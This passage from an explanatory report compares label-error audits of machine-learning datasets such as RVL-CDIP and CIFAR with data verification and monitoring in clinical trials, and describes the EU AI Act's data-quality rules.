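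The published figures suggest that letters account for most of the difference. In the sample, no category had an error rate above 16.9%. In the full review, 30.8% of letters were unknown or wrong, an increase of at least 13.9 points. Letters are one-sixteenth of the dataset, so this adds at least 0.87 points to the overall rate, enough to account for the entire gap. A sample of 1,000 letters should be accurate to within two or three points, so the reviewers had probably changed their minds about what counts as a letter. A larger sample judged by the old standard would not have closed the gap.

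The sample still came much closer to the full review than confident learning did, and people had to read only one training page in twenty. The sample was much less reliable for the worst category.

### How far the result applies

The reviewers judged the labels by criteria written after the labels were assigned. Another team might draw the line between letters and memos elsewhere, and a single rule can greatly change the error count. If 3.8% of all invoice pages are checks, the rule for checks alone makes about 950 labels wrong. The opposite rule would have made about 2,200 budget labels wrong. A model trained on the old labels has no information about either rule. Confident learning can find labels that depart from a dataset's usual practice, but it cannot detect that the practice itself conflicts with an outside standard.

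The audit tested only confident learning, and other methods may cope better with errors in one direction. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, planted errors in 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In one version, a mislabelled image could be given any other class, while in the other, all mislabelled images from the same class were given the same wrong label. They also used CIFAR-10N, which contains real mistakes by human annotators. Each method selected as many images as there were errors, and the researchers counted the errors it missed.

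| Dataset | Type of error | Error rate | Missed by confident learning | Missed by averaging method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Any wrong class | 20% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | One wrong class | 20% | 33.1% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Any wrong class | 20% | 13.7% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | One wrong class | 20% | 63.1% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10N | Human mistakes | 9% | 37.4% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10N | Human mistakes | 40% | 16.5% | 12.6% |

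Confident learning missed far more errors when all the errors went in one direction. The other method did much better. It averages a model's predictions over all of training, including the early stages before the model has memorized the wrong labels. Nobody has published a test of this method on RVL-CDIP.

The planted errors were easier to find in one respect, because they fell on random images within each class and left about 80% of the images of any kind with the right label. In RVL-CDIP, some errors are concentrated on one kind of page, such as the placeholder, which usually has the wrong label. A model trained on those labels may never learn the right answer, even early in training.

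On human mistakes, confident learning missed a larger share of errors at an error rate of 9% than at 40%, which does not support the common claim that these methods work best when errors are rare. Part of the difference comes from the test, since a method that is allowed to select only 9% of the images has less chance of including any given error. The 9% set also combines the votes of three annotators, which probably removed careless slips and left mistakes that several people made. Whether errors are random seems to matter more than whether they are rare. Goswami and colleagues also found that planted errors were harder to detect when they depended on the record or its class, and confident learning ranked last of the four methods they tested.

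Better methods can still undercount. Li and colleagues examined models that had memorized nearly all the wrong labels in their training data. In these models, comparing predictions with labels found at most 1% of the errors. Their own method, which identifies which parts of the model a record would change, found 31% to 72% of the errors, and at least 94% of the records it flagged were mislabeled. In the best of these cases, a true error rate of about 40% would be counted as about 30%, by the formula above.

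A count is easier to interpret when somebody has measured how much the program misses. The RVL-CDIP audit also used a program to count test pages with a near-copy in the training set. The researchers first judged 1,472 pairs of pages by hand and found that the program made no false matches but recognized only 82.9% of the real matches. It found near-copies for 35.2% of test pages, so the true share is probably higher.

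### Training on the corrected pages

The researchers corrected the labels on the "wrong" pages and removed the unknown, mixed and unsure ones, which left 296,605 of the 320,000 training pages. They made the same changes to the test set. LayoutLMv3 had scored 94.8% on the original test set. On the corrected one, it scored 94.6% without retraining and 97.5% after retraining. These two scores use the same test pages, so the increase comes from the better training data.

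In a further comparison, the researchers also removed the identification codes and the test pages that had near-copies. With all three changes, the 13 retrained models scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than on the original benchmark, and some changed rank. A simple classifier that combines word counts with ready-made image features rose from 93.1% to 96.0%, overtaking LayoutLM, an earlier version of LayoutLMv3, which rose from 93.4% to 95.2%.

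The label corrections helped much more on documents from other sources. On a separate set of 1,002 pages, the seven image models gained 10.0 to 15.7 points. LayoutLMv3 rose from 83.7% to 97.2%, almost entirely because it recognized handwriting better. Versions trained on the original labels identified 16% to 31% of the 176 handwritten pages, compared with 93% for those trained on the corrected labels. Removing only the codes from the training pages raised LayoutLMv3's overall score to just 85.6%, so the labels were the main problem. The researchers chose these pages using their own understanding of the categories, which could favor models trained on their corrections, but there is little room to disagree about whether a page is handwritten.

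## How do clinical trials check their data, and is anything similar required of AI datasets?

Clinical trials check their data at several stages, and some of the checks are done by people independent of those who collected the data. Regulators use trial results to decide whether a company may sell a new drug, so they expect to be able to trace an important number back to a patient. AI datasets have no comparable system. The closest legal requirement is in the European Union's AI Act, but it covers only some AI systems and will not apply until December 2027.

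### One blood-pressure reading

In a trial of a drug for high blood pressure, a nurse might measure a patient's systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, as 128 and write it in the medical record. A trial coordinator later looks up the reading and copies it to a case report form, which has the same questions for every patient. Researchers call this step medical record abstraction. In older trials the form was on paper, and a clerk then typed its contents into the trial database. Today the coordinator usually types the reading directly into a web form.

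A clinical trial's sponsor, often a drug company or university, is responsible for checking the data. The international standard for this work is the *E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* from ICH, a council of drug regulators and industry associations.

Clinical trials first check data as it is entered. If the coordinator types a systolic pressure of 1280 or leaves the box empty, the web form shows a warning. It can also compare boxes, for example to catch a systolic pressure lower than the diastolic. But if the coordinator mistakenly copies 146 from an earlier visit, the form accepts it, because 146 is an ordinary reading. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates* that only a comparison with the medical record will reveal a wrong value that looks plausible.

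When a value looks doubtful, the sponsor sends the hospital a query, which is a request to confirm or correct it. Under the ICH guideline, the sponsor should not change a value unless the investigator (the doctor in charge of the trial at that hospital) has agreed in advance, and records from around the time of the original entry should support each correction. The database keeps an audit trail, a log of the first value and every later one, with who made each change, when and, where relevant, why. ICH also says the sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data, since it could then make changes that nobody else could detect.

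In source data verification, a monitor working for the sponsor compares the database with the medical record, at the hospital or through remote access. A monitor who found 128 in one and 146 in the other would ask for a correction. ICH allows monitors to check a sample of values, and researchers have run randomized trials to find out how much of this checking is worthwhile.

If the hospital's blood-pressure cuff reads ten points too high, the record and the database will agree, so source data verification will find nothing. Central monitoring might catch the error. A statistician looks at the accumulated data from all the hospitals and may notice that one hospital's readings run high, or that they vary less than real patients' readings would. If the nurse misread the cuff once, probably no later check will find the mistake, because a single wrong value among thousands would not stand out.

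These checks correct errors, but they don't usually produce an error rate. A database audit does, by comparing a sample of values with a reference standard. (ICH uses "audit" for something else, an independent review of whether the sponsor's procedures are adequate.)

Finally, a regulator's inspectors may visit the hospital or the sponsor and ask to see the record behind the 128. ICH advises regulators not to ask routinely for the sponsor's own audit reports, to protect the independence of the auditors, who might otherwise be less frank.

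### Committees that judge results

The sponsor may also appoint an independent data monitoring committee to review safety and results at intervals and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The committee might recommend stopping if patients on the drug kept fainting. Its members do not compare the database with medical records, so they wouldn't learn that a 128 had become 146, and errors like this could mislead them.

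Some trials also have an adjudication committee, whose work is closer to relabeling a dataset. If an investigator reports that a patient had a stroke, the committee reviews the case and decides whether it meets the trial's written definition. ICH recommends that committee members not know which treatment the patient received, so that their expectations of the drug can't affect the decision. By contrast, the annotators who relabeled ImageNet saw two AI models' suggestions on the screen as they worked.

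### How many errors each step adds

*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) collected 93 papers from 1978 to 2008 that reported how many values in a medical database were wrong. It dropped nine outliers and pooled the rest.

| Step | How it works | Pooled error rate (95% interval) | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical record abstraction | A person finds the value in a medical record and copies it | 6.57% (5.51–7.72%) | 0.7–27.8% |
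| Optical scanning | Software reads a paper form | 0.74% (0.21–1.60%) | 0.02–3.6% |
| Single entry | One person types in the form | 0.29% (0.24–0.35%) | 0.04–6.5% |
| Double entry | Two people type in the form separately, and a third settles any differences | 0.14% (0.08–0.20%) | 0.04–0.33% |

Abstraction has more than 20 times the error rate of typing. Entering every form twice roughly halves the typing errors, but that removes only about 15 errors per 10,000 values, while abstraction may already have introduced 657. A sponsor that pays for double entry but never checks the abstraction may therefore miss most of the errors.

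The figures are rough. Only eight of the papers had a comparison group, so differences between hospitals or kinds of study may explain some of the differences between methods. Researchers with low error rates are probably more willing to publish them. The abstraction figure includes some typing errors, because in some studies staff copied values straight from the record into a database. The review ends in 2008, before most trials had moved to web forms, whose on-screen checks probably catch some abstraction errors.

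The review also relied on abstraction, since one person copied the error counts out of the papers. That person repeated the work on a tenth of the papers at least a year later, and the two attempts had 85% agreement on the number of errors.

Error rates this high can change a trial's results. Random errors make the difference between treated and untreated patients harder to detect, so a trial may miss a real benefit. Garza and colleagues conclude that, at the published error rates, a trial could need at least 20% more patients to keep the same chance of detecting an effect.

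Training and regular checks may reduce abstraction errors. Garza and colleagues' 2022 paper describes a study where staff at 30 US sites abstracted the records of about 1,800 newborns with opioid withdrawal. They were all trained and given a written guide to finding each value. A second person at each site then abstracted a sample of the records again, without seeing how the first had found the values. The site had to stop entering data until this check was complete. If the site's error rate was above a preset limit of 4.93%, it repeated the check on three more records, and staff who failed again were retrained.

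Software found 2,394 differences between the two versions of 215 records. When the staff checked these against the medical records, the first person's version was wrong in 573 cases. An auditor who counted every difference as that person's error would have reported more than four times the true number. Many of the AI audits described earlier also start from disagreements, either between a label and a model or between two annotators, and not all of them have a source like the medical records to show which side is right.

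The error rate also depended on whether the researchers counted blank boxes, though it was well under the preset limit either way. The 573 errors were 3.0% of the boxes that contained a value and about 1.2% of all the boxes, about 60% of which were blank.

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study*, used a slightly different calculation and put the newborn study's error rate at 1.04% to 2.57%, compared with 6.57% in the older literature. The training and checks may explain the lower rate, but the study had no comparison group of sites without them, and the records may have been easier to read than those in the older studies. Such care also seems unusual. Garza and colleagues cite a review of 36 studies that used abstraction, of which only three reported measuring and controlling their error rate.

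### Why one kind of audit finds 14 errors and another finds 976

Nahm, Pieper and Cunningham (2008) averaged the results of published audits in *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture*. Audits that compared the database with the case report forms found 14 errors per 10,000 values, or 0.14%. Audits that compared it with the medical records found 976, or 9.76%. (This is a simple average of 42 articles, which may be why it is higher than the pooled 6.57%.)

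An audit can reveal only errors introduced after its reference standard was created. Suppose a patient's medical record has a blood-pressure reading of 128, but the coordinator writes 146 on the trial form and a clerk types 146 into the database. An auditor would find the error by comparing the database with the medical record, but not by comparing it with the form. Neither comparison would reveal a misreading by the nurse, because the medical record would contain it too.

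The same is true of AI data. Comparing a copy of the iris data with Fisher's table will expose copying errors, but not any mistakes Anderson made when he measured the flowers.

The contrast between 14 and 976 exaggerates the effect, because most of the audits against medical records were of registries (large databases of patients with a particular condition), not trials. Nahm and colleagues report three addiction-treatment trials in which they checked the database against both the forms and the original documents. The error rates per 10,000 values were 0 against the forms and 8.3 against the original documents in the first trial, and 3.7 and 15.4 in the second. In the third, which used printed lists of the earlier data instead of forms, they were 20.3 and 40.5. Checking against the original documents found more errors in all three trials, but only about four times as many in the second and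 twice as many in the third, compared with the 70-fold difference between 14 and 976.

The original documents in these trials were mostly structured worksheets that staff filled in for the study, so nobody had to search a long medical record for the right number. Four newer addiction trials, in which staff typed the worksheets into a web form, averaged 14.3 errors per 10,000 values. The same data center audited an epilepsy trial whose staff worked from complicated hospital records, and found 139 errors in 3,250 values, or 428 per 10,000. Recording data in a structured form from the start seems to prevent many errors, but it leaves the auditor with no separate medical record to compare the worksheet with.

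### How many errors are too many?

Nahm and colleagues cite a survey by the Society for Clinical Data Management, a professional association, on the error rates its field accepts. The two most common limits were 50 and 10 errors per 10,000 values for a whole database, and 10 and zero for critical values, such as the trial's main result.

These limits are based more on custom than on evidence. Nahm and colleagues used a limit of 50 per 10,000 for the addiction trials and called the number "relatively arbitrary". The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, offers a more useful test: whether the data "support the same conclusions as error free data". By that test, the acceptable rate depends on which values are wrong and how people will use the data. The newborn study's limit of 4.93% was about ten times as high as 50 per 10,000, presumably because the study's designers knew how hard it is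 to abstract medical records.

The addiction trials show how researchers apply such a limit. Auditors visited each of 24 sites twice, once after it had enrolled 20–30% of its expected patients and again at 70–80%. By the first visit there was too much data for staff to clean up beforehand, but still time to prevent further mistakes. The auditors checked about 3,500 values per visit, which took half a day. They corrected random errors one by one. When they found a systematic error, they looked for its cause and corrected every similar case in the database. One trial had a much higher error rate than the others, and the auditors traced this to a single site. That site also had more computer problems and more departures from the trial's rules.

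Among AI datasets, ImageNet's validation set has about 1,200 wrong labels per 10,000 and RVL-CDIP has about 1,050, both more than 20 times the looser limit. A label is also a critical value, since the model learns from it or is scored against it. But the survey's limits are mainly for comparing a database with a form, where the right answer is written down. Deciding whether a page is a letter or a memo takes judgment, as reading a medical record does, so the average of 976 errors per 10,000 is probably a fairer comparison. By that measure, the labels in these two datasets are about as unreliable as data abstracted from medical records and not carefully checked.

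### What ICH E6(R3) asks for

ICH defines quality as fitness for purpose and does not set a maximum error rate. It asks the sponsor to identify, before the trial begins, which factors are critical to quality, meaning those that the patients' safety and the reliability of the results depend on. In the blood-pressure trial, these would include the readings, whether each patient met the conditions for joining, and any serious side effects, but probably not a patient's occupation.

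The amount of checking should be proportionate to the risk. Monitors should confirm that the most critical data match the medical records, and they can do this with samples. If monitors find problems in the first checks, the sponsor may need to enlarge the sample or check other kinds of data as well.

Where relevant, the sponsor should also set acceptable ranges in advance. For example, it might allow no more than 5% of patients to lack a final blood-pressure reading. If the trial goes outside the range, the sponsor has to find out whether there is a systemic problem and describe the deviation in the trial's final report. A limit set before anyone has seen the data is harder to adjust to fit the results.

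The guideline's principles and first annex, which cover all of this, took effect in the EU on July 23, 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. A second annex, which will take effect on January 15, 2027, covers trials that reuse data from routine care, among other things. Under this annex, sponsors should make sure that data collected for another purpose are suitable for the trial. This is the part of the guideline closest to the situation of AI developers, who mostly work with data that others collected for other purposes.

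In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the principles and first annex as final guidance on September 9, 2025, while the second annex was still a draft. According to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2025), the guidance is not binding, and companies can use another approach if it satisfies the law. Companies seeking drug approval still have good reason to follow the FDA's recommendations.

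### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" and complete for the system's intended purpose. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

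Article 10 does not say how many errors are acceptable or how to count them. The technical standards meant to help providers comply are late. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives the delay as one reason compliance has been a heavier burden than expected. The Act is more specific about bias, but a dataset can have many wrong labels without the kinds of bias it covers. Providers must look for biases in their data that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take steps to prevent and correct them.

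Article 10 places the duty on the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, rather than on whoever published the data. A company that trains a high-risk system on ImageNet would have to consider whether the labels are good enough, but Article 10 doesn't require ImageNet's maintainers to correct them. It also doesn't mention retrieval collections, so it is unclear whether it covers the documents that a finished system searches.

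Nobody has to comply with Article 10 yet. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, lists the AI Act as in force, but its provisions apply from different dates. The amendment, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the start date for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. The rules for systems built into products apply from August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026), a leasing trade association.

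### What AI datasets lack

Even a provider that wanted to copy the practices of clinical trials would run into several differences.

| | Clinical trial | Public AI dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | An original record for most values | Often nothing except the item and its label |
| Audit trail | A log of every change, with name and time | Often no history, and many separate copies |
| Responsible party | The sponsor | Often nobody after release |
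| Independent inspectors | Drug regulators | None with power over the publisher |
| Number of records | Often hundreds or thousands of patients | Up to hundreds of millions of items |

The lack of source documents is probably the hardest to overcome. A monitor can check the 128 against the original record, but no such record shows whether a scanned page is a letter. Some AI data, including the iris measurements and the text of EU laws, do have an original, so an auditor could do something very like source data verification on them. Labels that depend on judgment need something more like an adjudication committee, with written criteria and reviewers who can't see the old label or a model's answer.

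An audit trail would be much easier to add. Software developers already use programs that record every change to a file and who made it, and these work for label files too. But a log can't recover what nobody recorded, such as what the people who tagged the RVL-CDIP pages meant by "letter".

A trial sponsor can pay other companies to do the work but remains responsible for the quality of the data. AI data usually pass through several independent organizations. For example, a library tags some documents, a university turns them into a benchmark, and a company trains a product on it, each relying on the one before. Article 10 puts the legal duty on the last organization, which is furthest from the original documents and least able to find out how the labels were made.

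The prospect of an inspection may improve data even at sites that inspectors never visit. Nahm and colleagues suspect that expecting an audit gave staff at their sites a reason to be careful. Public AI datasets have the advantage that anyone can examine them, while trial records are confidential. Outsiders found many of the errors described in earlier sections, but they had no authority to make the owners correct them. The AI Act will give national authorities access to the data behind high-risk systems, which is closer to a drug inspection, but they will have power only over the system's provider, not the dataset's publisher.

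A dataset can be too large to check in full by hand and still be practical to sample. The addiction-trial auditors checked 3,500 values in half a day. At that pace, one person working every day of the year would need about 234 years to check a single fact on each of the 599 million web pages that Gracia searched. A random sample of those pages would take no longer to check than a clinical-trial sample of the same size, as long as the auditor had something reliable to compare the pages with.

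## Does checking every record work better than checking a sample?

In clinical trials, checking every record has rarely worked much better than checking a well-chosen sample. Auditors in a large randomized comparison found about as many serious problems at hospitals with full checks as at hospitals with partial ones. Sponsors who later verified a trial's data in bulk did not have to change their main conclusions. The evidence is thinner for high-risk trials and for invented data, and it applies only partly to AI datasets, because a model can still learn something false from an error that would cancel out in a trial.

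### The ADAMON study

Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) describe the comparison, called ADAMON, in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*. They randomly assigned 213 hospitals and clinics (sites) from 11 academic trials, 104 to extensive monitoring and 109 to risk-adapted monitoring. They assigned whole sites rather than patients because a monitor who finds a mistake retrains the staff, which affects everyone treated there.

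At the extensive sites, monitors confirmed that every patient existed and had signed a consent form, and compared all the trial data with the medical records. At the risk-adapted sites, they also checked existence and consent for everyone recruited so far, but checked other key data for only some patients. In medium-risk trials, a monitor visited after the first patient or two had joined and judged whether the site had noticeable problems. Later checks covered at least half of the patients at sites with problems and at least a fifth at other sites. The monitor also checked all of one patient's data at each site to look for systematic errors. In low-risk trials, each site had one visit covering at least a fifth of its patients. Central monitoring could prompt extra visits.

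Auditors from outside the trials then examined patients' files without knowing how each site had been monitored. They looked for major violations in five areas: consent, whether the patient qualified for the trial, treatment, measurement of the trial's main outcome, and reporting of serious medical events. They ignored violations that monitors had already corrected. They mostly counted broken rules rather than typing mistakes, so ADAMON is better evidence of how well a trial was run than of how accurate its database was.

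The auditors found major violations in the files of 996 of 1,618 patients (61.6%). The rate was 64.2% at sites with extensive monitoring and 59.2% at sites with risk-adapted monitoring, but these figures combine trials with very different rates. Brosteanu and colleagues therefore compared the two groups within each trial and combined the results. The estimated effect was −0.04 (95% interval −0.40 to 0.33), where a positive number would mean more violations under risk-adapted monitoring.

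These figures are on the logit scale, which converts a proportion p to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of its odds. If 60% of patients had a violation under extensive monitoring, an effect of −0.04 would make it 59% under risk-adapted monitoring, with an interval of 50% to 68%. Extensive monitoring took 2.1 times as many visits and 2.7 times as much time on site.

### How much worse is acceptable?

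ADAMON was a non-inferiority study, which tests whether a cheaper option could be worse than the usual one by more than a tolerable margin set in advance. ADAMON's margin was 0.60. The planners expected violations in about 7% of patients under extensive monitoring, and at that rate the margin allows a rise to 12%. Risk-adapted monitoring counted as non-inferior because the whole confidence interval was below the margin, with an upper end of 0.33.

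How strict this kind of conclusion is depends on its margin. On the logit scale, the same margin allows a bigger change in percentage points when violations are common. It would allow a rise from 60% to 73%, which few sponsors would call tolerable. The result is more reassuring than the margin, because an effect of 0.33 means a rise of at most 8.2 percentage points, whatever the starting rate.

The planners had expected violations in 5–10% of patients, but the rates ranged from 18% to 99%. In one trial, 67 of the 68 audited patients had a major violation. Such high rates suggest that the trials' rules were at fault as well as the staff. When Brosteanu and colleagues wrote the audit manuals, they found rules that were needlessly complex, ambiguous or in conflict with normal hospital practice. In 227 cases, staff had ignored a rule about when to change the treatment. Of the 292 consent violations,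 180 concerned the date next to the patient's signature. Comparing a database with medical records would not have prevented most of these violations. Patients who joined a site later had no fewer violations than earlier ones, so the monitors' visits don't seem to have improved the staff's habits.

The partial checks showed how common problems were. Monitors reported violations for 62.0% of the patients they fully checked at sites with extensive monitoring and 64.1% at sites with risk-adapted monitoring. A sponsor checking whether a trial had a problem would have learned about as much from the smaller number of patients.

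Extensive monitoring was better at uncovering serious medical events. The auditors found 290 events that staff had reported late or not at all. Of those at extensive sites, 18% had never reached the sponsor, compared with 31% of those at risk-adapted sites. The violation totals don't show this difference because a late report and a missing one each count as a violation.

Brosteanu and colleagues left out high-risk trials because their risk-adapted plan for those trials involved nearly as much checking as their extensive plan. ADAMON therefore provides no evidence for cutting checks when a treatment is much riskier than standard care.

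### Do warning signs show where to look?

A trial sponsor that can't visit every site might visit the ones that seem most likely to have problems. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues tested this approach in the TEMPER study (*Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, 2018). Three British cancer trials already used warning signs, or triggers, such as missing forms, slow answers to queries and departures from the trial's rules. Each time trial staff chose a site because of its triggers, the researchers paired it with one that had few or no triggers but a similar number of patients and length of time in the trial. Monitors then visited both sites and looked for major or critical problems that nobody had yet noticed.

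They made 42 pairs of visits. The table shows the share of sites with at least one new problem.

| Problems counted | Sites with warning signs | Matched sites | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All major or critical | 88% | 81% | 7 (−8 to 23) |
| Excluding repeat consent | 86% | 60% | 26 (8 to 44) |
| Excluding all consent problems | 69% | 45% | 24 (3 to 44) |
| Critical only | 36% | 19% | 17 (−2 to 35) |

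On the main measure, in the first row, the triggers barely distinguished the two kinds of site. They did better once the researchers excluded repeat consent, which is when patients sign a new form because the information about a drug has changed. A review committee had recommended this second analysis before anyone saw the results, and without knowing which sites had triggers, so the results did not influence the choice. Even then, 60% of the sites that looked fine had a serious problem, and a sponsor that visited only the suspicious sites would have missed them all.

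Few of the triggers were useful. Slow answers to queries, departures from the rules and the staff's general unease about a site were somewhat related to what monitors found. Missing forms and high recruitment, both common reasons for a visit, were not clearly related. Stenning and colleagues could judge the triggers only because they also visited sites the triggers had not flagged. Similarly, an archivist has to read some unflagged pages to learn what an error-finding program has missed.

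Better central checks might make many visits unnecessary. *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2020) reviews the 312 major and critical problems from TEMPER and proposes ways to prevent each kind or detect it without a visit. After asking 87 people who work on trials whether the proposals were practical, Cragg and colleagues concluded that 306 of the problems (98%) were avoidable or detectable in theory. For about half, a log at each site of which patients had signed the new consent form would be enough. They call this a best case, and nobody has tested the full set of proposals or worked out what it would cost.

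### What do visits add to central checks?

START, an international HIV trial, included a randomized test of routine on-site monitoring, reported in *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020). Monitors visited 99 sites once a year and made no annual visits to another 97. All sites had central monitoring, and local staff checked their own work twice a year.

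The researchers recorded major problems for 6.4% of patients at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others (odds ratio 1.7, interval 1.1 to 2.7). The visits were a way of finding problems, so the rate was probably higher because monitors found more, not because staff at visited sites broke more rules. The biggest difference was in patients who should not have been in the trial. The odds of finding one were 12 times as high at visited sites, but the interval is wide (1.8 to 85) because there were few cases.

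The visits cost more than $2 million. If the visited sites had recorded problems at the same rate as the others, they would have had about 79 patients with a problem instead of 134, so each additional patient cost roughly $37,000 to find. Wyman Engen and colleagues found no altered or fraudulent data in either group and concluded that the visits were of limited value to START.

### How strong is the evidence overall?

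Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research, searched for studies comparing ways of monitoring clinical trials and found only eight up to March 2021. Its review, *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, pools two large studies that compared risk-based with extensive monitoring. The risk of a major or critical problem was 1.03 times as high under risk-based monitoring, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.33. The reviewers have moderate certainty that risk-based monitoring is not inferior, but the interval includes a risk about a third higher.

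The French trial OPTIMON also compared full with risk-adapted monitoring, but it did not establish that the lighter, risk-adapted approach was non-inferior, as Kondo, Kamiyoshihara and colleagues (2021) mention in *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan*. The result doesn't clearly confirm ADAMON's, but it isn't evidence that the lighter approach was worse, because an imprecise study can fail to rule out a difference that does not exist.

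Kondo and colleagues' own trial, of a diabetes treatment, had only 67 patients at 11 sites. Monitors checked part of the data at some sites and all of it at others, then later checked everything they had skipped. None of the skipped data in the highest-risk category needed correcting. However, the researchers had reserved partial checks for sites they already knew and judged low-risk.

The evidence on other approaches is even weaker. For visits based on warning signs, Cochrane reports a risk ratio of 1.83 in their favor, but the confidence interval, 0.51 to 6.55, is too wide to show whether they work better. In another study, monitors verified only selected values, and the final data had errors in about 1.5% more values than after full verification. Selective verification also made more work for data managers.

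### What did full verification change?

Some sponsors have analyzed a trial after light checks and then verified it thoroughly, which shows directly what the extra work achieved. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* (Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of the drug cediranib for ovarian cancer. The university team that ran it had made few site visits. After the drug appeared to work, its manufacturer, AstraZeneca, wanted to apply for approval and expected regulators to require more.

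Monitors spent 594 visit days comparing the forms of 486 patients with their medical records, and raised 3,253 queries. Staff also compared the database with the forms and found 36 errors in 7,686 key values, or 0.47%, just under the 0.5% limit they had set. That rate excludes mistakes in copying from the medical records, because the contractor that checked the records did not give the team a summary of the changes.

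The checks did not change the trial's main result, a hazard ratio of 0.57, which means that at any given time patients who received the drug were 43% less likely to die or have their cancer progress than patients who did not. A separate review of the scans, by radiologists who did not know who had received the drug, found a somewhat smaller benefit, with a ratio of 0.64. The checks were the trial team's main task for about two years, and Embleton-Thirsk and colleagues found them hard to justify.

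The I-SPY COVID trial, which tested 11 drugs in patients with severe COVID-19, cost even more to verify. Staff filled in a short daily checklist for each patient, and nobody compared the data with medical records while the trial was running. A government funder later asked for verification. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this changed 1,234 of 340,532 data fields (0.36%). Nine patients' recovery dates changed, typically by two days, and monitors found two medical events missing from the database. The work took about 61,000 hours and cost $6.1 million, or nearly $5,000 for each changed field.

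None of the trial's conclusions changed, but ten of the 11 drugs had fallen well short of the large benefit the trial was designed to detect, so a few changed dates were unlikely to reverse those results. Verification also covered only 30% of patients, and the sites and monitors did not choose them at random. On the other hand, the 1,234 changes include some that staff made for other reasons during the same months, so verification alone may have found fewer errors.

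An earlier British trial in advanced cancer shows that verification can matter for results other than the main one. In *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012) compared the original data on 533 patients with a version that monitors had fully verified. The monitors found 29 missing dates of death and 13 wrong ones, including two that were off by exactly a year. The errors were spread evenly between the treatment groups, and the hazard ratio for survival was 1.18 in both versions.

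The result for tumor shrinkage did change. The odds that a tumor shrank were 2.45 times as high with the new treatment in the original data, but only 1.67 times as high in the verified data. The monitors had found 125 scans that were missing from the original data.

The verified figure may not be right either. The monitors missed 35 scans that the original data included, and they failed to notice that four patients had not qualified for the trial. Tudur Smith and colleagues also checked dates of death against the national death register. This gave the same hazard ratio and cost about £2,000, compared with an estimated £21,000 for sending monitors to check the same dates.

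### Invented data

Comparing a database with medical records does not reveal fraud if somebody has invented the records too. Tudur Smith and colleagues mention a European stroke trial in which one site made up data on 438 patients. Monitors who visited the site missed the fraud, but central monitoring detected it, because invented data can look normal for each patient and still have odd patterns overall.

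Averaging the data often hides such patterns. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) examined 526 trials submitted to the journal. One check used only the averages in each manuscript. Random assignment should give the treatment groups similar ages and weights, but not suspiciously similar ones, so Carlisle calculated how likely each trial's figures were to arise by chance. The journal also asked for a spreadsheet of every patient's data for 153 of the trials.

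Carlisle found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%) and in 6 of the other 373 (2%). Of these 73 trials, 61 had passed the check on averages, with a probability above 1%. The copied blocks in one 536-row spreadsheet became obvious only when Carlisle sorted the patients by age, height and weight, after the journal had published the trial.

The two groups of trials were not alike, so access to the spreadsheets can't explain the whole gap between 44% and 2%. At first the journal asked for spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious. From 2019 it asked for them routinely from the countries that sent it the most trials, and about 43% of the spreadsheets from that period still contained false data. Carlisle alone made the judgments, and he counted impossible values and wrong calculations as false, as well as fraud. He considered 43 of the 73 trials bad enough that a journal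 would have retracted them.

### What applies to AI datasets

Errors did little harm in these trials partly because a trial measures a difference between two groups. Suppose every hospital's blood-pressure cuff reads ten points too high. If the true averages are 130 with a drug and 140 without it, the trial records 140 and 150, and the ten-point difference is still correct. Random errors also seldom favor one group. But a model trained on the same data to estimate patients' blood pressure would overestimate it by about ten points.

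ICON6 had an error of this kind. During the trial, the standard scale for grading side effects changed to count a single blood-pressure reading of 140 over 90 as grade 2 hypertension, but some doctors kept using the old definition. Verification raised the worst hypertension grade for 12% of patients during chemotherapy and 12% in the later phase of treatment, and lowered it for none. Embleton-Thirsk and colleagues found no sign that the error favored either treatment, so the comparison between them remained valid. But a model trained on the unverified data would have learned to underestimate how often patients develop hypertension.

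A test that ranks AI models is closer to a trial, since every model is scored against the same wrong labels. This helps explain why correcting labels hardly changed the ranking of the best classifiers on ImageNet-Hard. But the errors don't cancel out when one model has learned them and another has not, as seems to have happened with EVA-02 and GPT-4o on ImageNet.

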